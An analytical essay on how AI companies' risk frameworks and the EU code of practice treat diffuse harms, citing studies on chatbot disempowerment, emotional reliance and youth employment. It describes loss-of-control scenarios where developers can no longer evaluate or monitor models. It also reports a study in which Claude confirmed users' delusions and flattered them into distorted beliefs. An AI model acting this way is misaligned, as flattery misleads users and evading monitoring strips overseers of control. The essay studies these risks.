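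Meta reserved its strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. This resembles the but-for test and has a similar weakness. Suppose three companies each have a model that could guide the same cyberattack. If any one model disappeared, the attackers could use another, so none uniquely enables the attack, just as no single vote decided the 11–0 election.

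In 2026 Meta replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where the test is mostly whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. All three models could do that. Meta also redefined "net new" so that analysts now compare a risk with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Under the old wording, a rival's model might have counted as an existing tool, and a danger that several companies created together might not have counted as net new for any of them.

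The requirement to describe actors also became weaker. In 2025 Meta defined threat scenarios as descriptions of how different actors might use a model to cause a catastrophe. In 2026 it defined them only in terms of how a model might contribute to one.

Meta's criteria still include speed, and Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may not meet them because they "unfold gradually" or can be partly remedied. It leaves these to its other safety processes. Strictly, a gradual harm that nobody can remedy should still qualify, since the criterion is "instantaneous *or* irremediable". Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be such a harm. A reviewer who checked only whether it was instantaneous would wrongly exclude it.

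Meta does include one harm that consists of many small losses. Its catastrophic outcomes include large-scale fraud, such as "pig butchering", in which a criminal befriends somebody online and talks them into handing over their savings. The harm to each victim can take months and no single theft is a catastrophe, but Meta considers the total.

Suppose AI-assisted scammers take $5,000 each from 200,000 people, and a popular chatbot's poor pension advice costs another 200,000 people the same amount. Each group loses $1 billion, but Meta's risk areas cover the fraud and not the bad advice. This is close to the matched pair that critics of the concreteness requirement need. The criminal's goal provides a natural way to group many small frauds, as in Schneier's attack trees, but there is no similar basis for grouping the losses from bad advice.

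The two harms may still deserve different treatment. Scammers change their methods when a company blocks them, while a company could correct bad pension advice with an ordinary update. Good advice from the same chatbot might save other users more than $1 billion, whereas fraud benefits only the people committing it. Meta may have other staff who would handle the pension problem. But a reviewer could consider these reasons, which concern tractability and net harm, only after adding up the losses from the bad advice.

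### Why the companies want speed

The Frontier Model Forum, which explains the companies' shared reasoning, recommends these frameworks for risks with four features: AI makes the danger significantly worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible pathway to the harm, and the harm could be instant or irreversible. A pathway can be credible even if it is unlikely. The Forum wants companies to allow for realistic progress in AI without becoming too speculative.

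It justifies the emphasis on speed on the grounds that sudden harms give little warning, so developers may have no time to respond. Suppose two harms would each cost $200 billion if nobody intervened. One arrives in a day. The other costs $10 billion a year for 20 years, but a government would notice and stop it after three years. Waiting would cost $200 billion in the first case and $30 billion in the second, so preparing early is worth much more for the sudden harm.

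But if the government took 15 years to stop the slow harm, waiting would cost $150 billion, and the advantage of preparing for the sudden one would be fairly small. The argument for prioritizing sudden harms therefore depends on somebody watching for slow harms and being able to act on them. Governments noticed climate change early enough to act and still let emissions grow. Slow harms can also lack clear warning signs, because they may not begin on any particular day.

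The Forum has another reason, unrelated to concreteness. People in different countries generally agree that a chemical attack is bad, and international law already covers some of these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. A company with users in many countries that tried to limit persuasion would have to decide when an argument becomes manipulation, and some of its customers would object whatever it decided. This difficulty doesn't apply to every diffuse harm, since nobody wants more missed diagnoses.

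### Risks without a human culprit

Companies' frameworks cover AI self-improvement, so they are not limited to harms that someone intends. OpenAI worries that AI could speed up research so much that the company's oversight methods would no longer keep up. This could happen even if the model isn't misaligned at the start. The speedup would come from many small contributions, as researchers get help with one experiment after another. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

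The pathway from there to severe harm is vague, and OpenAI describes the possible consequences as "hard-to-predict". It still judged the risk plausible and tracked it, which shows that it can apply its demand for a pathway leniently. The pathway for persuasion is at least as clear. The more important differences between the two risks may be that OpenAI can measure the speed of its own research and can decide to slow it down.

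Meta is also lenient about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Its analysts noticed that many of the pathways to catastrophe run through the same few failures, and concentrated on two: the company can no longer evaluate a model before release, or can no longer monitor it in use. They did not try to list the catastrophes that might follow, because many are hard to foresee. One of the scenarios is simply that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta assumes that this would eventually lead to a catastrophe and doesn't ask for the steps in between.

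Analysts could group the pathways of other risks, such as the invented risk B, by a shared point of failure in the same way. For gradual disempowerment, that point might be voters' ability to remove a government that ignores them. Analysts would have to show that many of the pathways involve losing that ability.

These examples count against the claim that companies ignore every harm without a human culprit. They are weaker evidence against the broader claim that companies look for an actor of some kind, human or AI, because the AI system is the actor in most loss-of-control scenarios. Self-improvement is a better counterexample because it requires neither a malicious person nor a disobedient AI system.

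### The EU code

The companies chose their own criteria, whereas independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The first draft of the EU code, in November 2024, listed six of what the EU calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights had moved to a separate list that companies could choose to consider.

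One argument for the cut is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Even a very simple program can discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination arguably falls outside that definition. The Act also has separate rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, where the company that builds or uses a system knows far more about the applicants than the developer of the underlying model.

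Civil society groups objected that the code would give fundamental rights less protection than the Act had promised. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, complaining that the code neglected threats to reliable information. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also protested that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that Parliament and governments had agreed on. The Act's preamble supports their objections, since its description of systemic risks mentions harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation.

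The argument from the definition is also weaker than it looks. A biased program used by one employer affects only that employer's applicants, but if 1,000 employers rely on the same advanced model, they may all reject an applicant it misjudges. Weak models can discriminate too, but only a model good enough for everyone to adopt can produce that pattern.

The final code, published in July 2025, kept the four specified risks and strengthened the wider duty. Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include the concentration of power and risks to mental health, democratic processes and non-discrimination. The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Speed and the ability of a few actors or events to trigger the harm make discrete risks more likely to qualify, while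 wide reach and compounding effects do the same for diffuse ones.

The duty to look beyond the listed risks allows companies to include diffuse harms, but each company initially decides whether a risk qualifies. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary for the code, covers only the four risks that the code specifies. OpenAI may have considered others and had good reasons for rejecting them, and it is only one company. Still, the compulsory list seems to have had much more effect here than the duty to look further, since it led OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped the year before.

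### Other reasons for leaving a risk out

Small size is not a general explanation for why companies left out diffuse harms. If AI cost 100 million people $2,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A high threshold excludes small risks whether or not they are diffuse. It creates a bias against diffuse harms only when it applies to each incident separately, as it does in California's law.

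A better explanation is that other rules cover the missing risks. Discrimination is already illegal in the EU, and the AI Act regulates hiring systems directly, so leaving discrimination out of the code's compulsory list may do limited damage. The explanation works less well for persuasion, because OpenAI's other policies don't set a capability level that would delay a release. It doesn't work for gradual disempowerment, because no law makes anyone responsible for checking whether governments still depend on their citizens.

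The third explanation is that one company can't fix these problems, which was also Google DeepMind's reason for setting structural risks aside. The paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at DeepMind sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy each needs. Misuse calls for keeping dangerous capabilities away from adversaries, misalignment for better training and oversight, and mistakes for ordinary safety engineering. Structural risks, which include AI companions that distort people's relationships and the gradual loss of control over political and economic decisions, have no common technical remedy.

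Needing help from society can't be the whole reason, though, because companies also need it against pandemics. If a model reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold in biology, OpenAI would halt development and contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. It also promises to support better cyberdefence policies, yet it still tracks both biological and cyber risks.

The difference may be that a company can also reduce some risks by acting alone. It can train a model to refuse questions about making a virus more infectious, with little effect on most customers. It can't remove a model's ability to persuade as cleanly, because charities writing to donors use the same ability as propagandists. And one company couldn't prevent unemployment by refusing to automate work, since employers would buy the service elsewhere. This is a good reason for a company to give risks like persuasion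 and unemployment less attention.

This explanation fits AI companions less well, because their harm is diffuse but the company can do much to remedy it. It can change how often its chatbot flatters people or encourages them to come back, and compare the effects on different groups of users.

### What researchers list and what they fear

Researchers who catalogue AI risks have less reason to focus on what one company can fix. MIT's AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues published in 2024, collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and recorded the cause of each. The main cause was an AI system for 51% of the risks, a human for 34%, and something else or unclear for the other 15%. Intentional risks made up 35% of the total and unintentional ones 37%. About 65% of the risks arose after a model's release, compared with 10% before it.

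People who write about AI risk evidently don't insist on a villain, human or otherwise. But each risk's cause has to be coded as human, AI or unclear, so a harm that comes from competition between firms may get any of the three labels, depending on how its author phrased it. The percentages are also shares of entries in a list, so ten descriptions of biased software count for ten times as much as one description of a pandemic, whatever the likely damage.

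Testing a model before release can reveal some risks that arise afterwards. A test in March, for example, can show that a model would help an attacker in June. The share of risks that arise after release is therefore not necessarily a reason to criticize companies that test models beforehand. The criticism is fairer for harms that depend on how millions of people use a model over several years.

Surveys give a better idea of what experts take seriously. In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI would be most likely to happen. The results, published in 2021, were based on 75 replies. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligent system, war and deliberate misuse, as well as a diffuse one in which AI gradually steers society toward goals that are easy to measure and people lose the ability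 to correct course. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

That survey is now old, and it covered a small community. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about the next 30 years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought so about manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. The respondents were experts on AI, not on elections or inequality, and greater concern about one harm doesn't necessarily mean they expected it to do more damage than the others.

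A more recent survey by Saeri and colleagues asked experts to estimate probabilities. The experts thought that if organisations and governments carried on as usual, competitive dynamics would be about four fifths as likely as weapons and cyberattacks to cause a catastrophe. Every company framework discussed here covers weapons and cyberattacks, but none includes competition between developers as a risk category.

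OpenAI does mention competition, but as a reason to relax its rules. If a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, provided it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom but might not stop one. Suppose safeguards can be scored from 0 to 100, and two companies at 90 have both adopted this rule. If a third company released a similar model with a score of 40, both could drop to 41 and still follow the rule, if each judged that its own change added little to the existing danger.

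## Attempts to measure diffuse AI harms

OpenAI's framework prioritizes dangers that engineers can measure by testing a model before its release. Such tests can't measure most diffuse harms, but researchers can look for them later in records of what people tell chatbots and whom employers hire. If researchers can find a harm in those records without identifying who caused it, a diffuse risk can meet the demand for observable evidence even though it fails the demand for a specific actor.

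### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

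To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed somebody's delusion about a government plot.

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of the total.

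A rate of 0.076% sounds negligible until someone multiplies it by the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues did this for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000.

If a billion people each had one conversation a day, the figure would be 760,000. These totals are only illustrations, because other companies' chatbots behave differently and attract different users.

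These figures are also totals of conversations, not people. A rate of 76,000 a day, or nearly 28 million a year, could mean 76,000 people who each have one such conversation every day, or nearly 28 million people who each have one a year. In the first case a company might look for ways to help a small group, and in the second it would do better to change how its chatbot talks to everyone. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell these cases apart or detect the slow accumulation that Li and colleagues had in mind when they wrote of trajectory neglect.

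Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so.

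The figures could also be too high. More than 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grades. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe would pass. Small errors also matter more because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly graded 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as precise, and they published their grading instructions so that other companies could repeat the exercise.

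A deeper limitation is that a transcript can't show what the person would have believed without Claude. Somebody who thinks the neighbours are spying on them may have thought so for years. To find out whether Claude made the belief worse, researchers could randomly give some users a version that questions such beliefs, and interview everyone a few months later. If users of the ordinary version were no more deluded or regretful than the others, that would be strong evidence against the harm.

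The study therefore meets the demand for an observable and supplies part of a pathway. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with people who wanted agreement, and they then built on what it had told them. Nobody in this account intends harm. The company that trains the assistant may satisfy a lenient version of the demand for an actor, but the harm was visible in the transcripts before anyone had decided whom to blame.

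The results provide much less evidence about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues point out that people could lose their influence over economies and states whether or not chatbots distort their beliefs. Someone could have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but still have no influence over how their society is run.

### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on emotional reliance came from MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to nine groups, which differed by mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and by topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive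 use.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This result attracted the most concern, but it is the weakest part of the evidence because the researchers assigned each participant a type of chatbot, not an amount of use. People who were becoming lonely for other reasons may have used it more.

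The randomised comparisons were less alarming. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used a voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but also less dependent. These comparisons need care because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it, with averages of 4.35 minutes a day for text and 6.16 for the expressive voice. If extra time with a chatbot harms people, adjusting for time would hide some of the harm done by the more engaging version.

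Every group in Fang and colleagues' trial used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot but cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes. A stronger trial would randomly assign people to no chatbot, five minutes a day or an hour a day. If the hour-a-day group ended up no lonelier or more dependent than the others, the worry about heavy use would look much weaker, at least over the period of the trial.

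Trials of this size are also bad at finding rare harms. Suppose that chatbots seriously damage the lives of 1 in every 1,000 users. A trial with 981 participants would include about one such person on average, and the chance that it included none would be

0.999⁹⁸¹ ≈ 37%.

Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million damaged lives.

Conversation records are better for finding small groups. For a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, they linked conversations to accounts, so they could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. They also surveyed 4,076 users, but the respondents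 had chosen to answer a pop-up on the website, whereas voice mode was at first available only on phones.

Records can show which people to worry about, and a trial can then test whether the chatbot is responsible. Both methods meet the demand for something observable without needing a culprit, but so far neither has shown how much harm chatbots cause. Outsiders would also struggle to do this work alone, because the companies hold the records.

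### Why the cause of a 19% gap is disputed

Payroll records show what happened to people and not only what they typed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

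Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Compared with where it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was lower by

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

The 19% figure measures how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell behind their employment in other occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. Because the other occupations grew, there would have been a gap of 9% even if employment in the exposed ones had stayed level. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

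If AI caused this employment gap, the gap is a clear example of a diffuse harm. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Thousands of employers may each have decided to hire one or two fewer beginners, and none of them could have closed the gap alone by hiring more. The people harmed are as hard to identify as the employers responsible, because a graduate who sends out 50 applications can't know which extra jobs would have existed without AI.

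Several details do point towards AI. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. It was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, much as lung cancer was most common among the heaviest smokers. However, those states may differ in other ways.

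Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in 2025. One rival explanation is that American interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Another is that remote work makes it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, while allowing for other differences between them:

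| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference, but adjusting for education halved the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap could be due to chance. What this means depends on why education matters, which the payroll data can't show. If the pandemic damaged students' education, graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so having a degree may be part of why AI can replace someone. In that case, adjusting for education removes some of the effect the economists are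 trying to measure.

The dispute over remote work is also unresolved. Two other economists, Lambert and Schindler, found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP records and still found a link. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from job advertisements and online professional profiles.

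Some of the decline might only be the end of a pandemic boom. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall returned it to its earlier level by late 2022, so the end of the boom doesn't explain the remaining 17 or so.

The most serious doubt is whether the gap is this large outside ADP's customers. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, which was within the survey's margin of error, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly for education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may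 explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

Research in France has found a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer employees were also leaving, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many staff as other firms.

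These findings are compatible. Suppose a firm with 100 employees normally loses ten a year and hires ten. If only six leave and it hires six, it still has 100 employees, but it has hired four fewer young people. Anyone who measured only the number of employees would see no change. The drop in hiring may also be innocent, since the firm may need fewer hires because fewer people left.

Remote work complicates the French results as well. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring for office jobs and noted that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. To separate the two possible causes, economists need jobs exposed to only one of them, such as bank teller jobs, which are exposed to AI but hard to do from home.

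Asking employers for their reasons would not settle the matter. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and warned that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they are making for other reasons. Requiring a named cause for each job loss would therefore count some losses that AI didn't cause, and it would also miss the jobs that employers never advertised.

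The labour-market studies meet the demand for an observable outcome and offer a plausible pathway, in which AI takes over the routine work that employers used to give beginners, but they identify no actor. The 19% gap is an association, like the measures of a bank's contribution to financial systemic risk, and economists can't calculate how much of it is attributable to AI without a comparable labour market that has no AI. Later data could still greatly weaken the case for blaming AI if the gap closed while firms used more AI, or if it became just as wide in jobs where AI mainly assists people.

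ADP and the chatbot companies had collected their records for other purposes, so nobody needed a detailed threat model to justify the expense of collecting them. The Stanford team now updates its main results every month. A government's declining interest in its citizens leaves no similar record, so somebody would have to pay for new measurements before knowing whether there was any decline to find.

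### Hazards without an attacker or a broken part

Researchers need some idea of where to look before they can measure a harm. Engineers have ways to work this out that don't begin with an attacker, and some don't require any component to fail. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed one of these, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines, although the legs and the software both worked as designed.

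An analyst using STPA first decides which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, the loss might be people making important decisions they later regret. The condition might be people relying on the chatbot's judgement while it keeps confirming whatever they already think.

The next step is to draw who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. The company controls the chatbot through training and learns about the results from users' ratings. The chatbot influences the user through its replies and learns about the user only from what they type. The analyst then considers four ways in which an action by either controller could be unsafe:

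| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The company doesn't retrain a chatbot that has become more flattering |
| Somebody takes it when it is harmful | The company trains the chatbot to give more of the replies that users rate highly |
| It comes too early or too late | The chatbot suggests talking to a friend after the user has already ended a relationship |
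| It stops too soon or continues too long | The chatbot keeps writing all of a user's messages to a partner for months |

Finally, the analyst asks why a competent controller might do these things. In the second example, the company may be relying on misleading information. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential positively more often than they did conversations in general. A company could therefore respond to its customers' ratings as it intended and make the problem worse.

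That scenario can be tested, and the first evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues took 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over people's judgements, generated 32 replies to each, and chose among them using a standard preference model, which predicts what people will like. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The result counts against the idea that ordinary training strongly encourages such replies, but it suggests that ordinary training won't remove them either. A better test would train one chatbot on users' immediate ratings and another on what users thought a month later. If both groups of users regretted equally few decisions, the analyst could drop the scenario.

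STPA meets the demand for a pathway well. It identifies people who could change something, such as the company's training team, without implying that they did wrong. It meets the demand for an observable only indirectly, by showing what to measure. Its main weakness is that it produces no probabilities, so a funder who received 50 scenarios would not know which to study first. An analyst can also leave a controller out of the diagram, just as one can leave competitive pressure out of a threat model. If several companies are racing one another, the analyst may find that nobody controls the race, which is useful to know but doesn't provide a remedy.

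Probabilistic risk assessment offers a way to quantify diffuse harms. Engineers used it in the Apollo programme and now use it to estimate, for example, how likely different sequences of events are to damage a nuclear reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) extends it to harms that spread through society. In the paper's risk-pathway modelling, assessors trace how a capability or other aspect of an AI system could lead to harm and how that harm could grow. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate and combine the results in a report card. Adding risks together could reduce the bias that arises when a funder screens pathways one at a time.

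Nobody has decades of failure records for advanced AI, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, such as "between 1% and 10%", instead of exact probabilities. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots. Between 1% and 10% of them become heavy users, between 1% and 10% of those drift away from their friends as a result, and between 10% and all of those become seriously lonely. The number of people harmed is then somewhere between

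1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10,000

and

1,000,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 10 million.

This range is too wide to help much in deciding how much to spend, but it shows where research would help. If a trial found that fewer than 1% of heavy users drift away from their friends because of the chatbot, the upper figure would fall to 1 million. If it found that none do, it would rule out this pathway. The method therefore meets the pathway demand and, once researchers have measured the steps, the observable demand.

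It doesn't require a malicious actor, but it does start from an AI system, so it could underestimate harms that many systems produce together. If 20 companies' chatbots each contribute a twentieth of the loneliness, an assessor who examines them separately could give all 20 fairly good ratings.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes a more basic objection to risk-based regulation in general. Listing risks in advance assumes that causes lead to effects in a stable way, but companies adapt to each new rule and the harm moves elsewhere. Paz thinks better risk models can't fix this. For example, if a regulator limited how long people could talk to one chatbot, the heaviest users might switch to another with fewer safeguards.

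Wisakanto and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They argue that conventional fault trees are not enough for AI, because an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram, and they want assessors to consider how harms can worsen one another. Paz instead proposes mapping the connections between companies, users and regulators and simulating how they would respond to a rule. Anyone building that simulation would still have to specify what makes a user switch chatbots and how many would do so. Paz therefore gives a good reason to revise a pathway whenever people's behaviour changes, but the proposed simulation still needs one.
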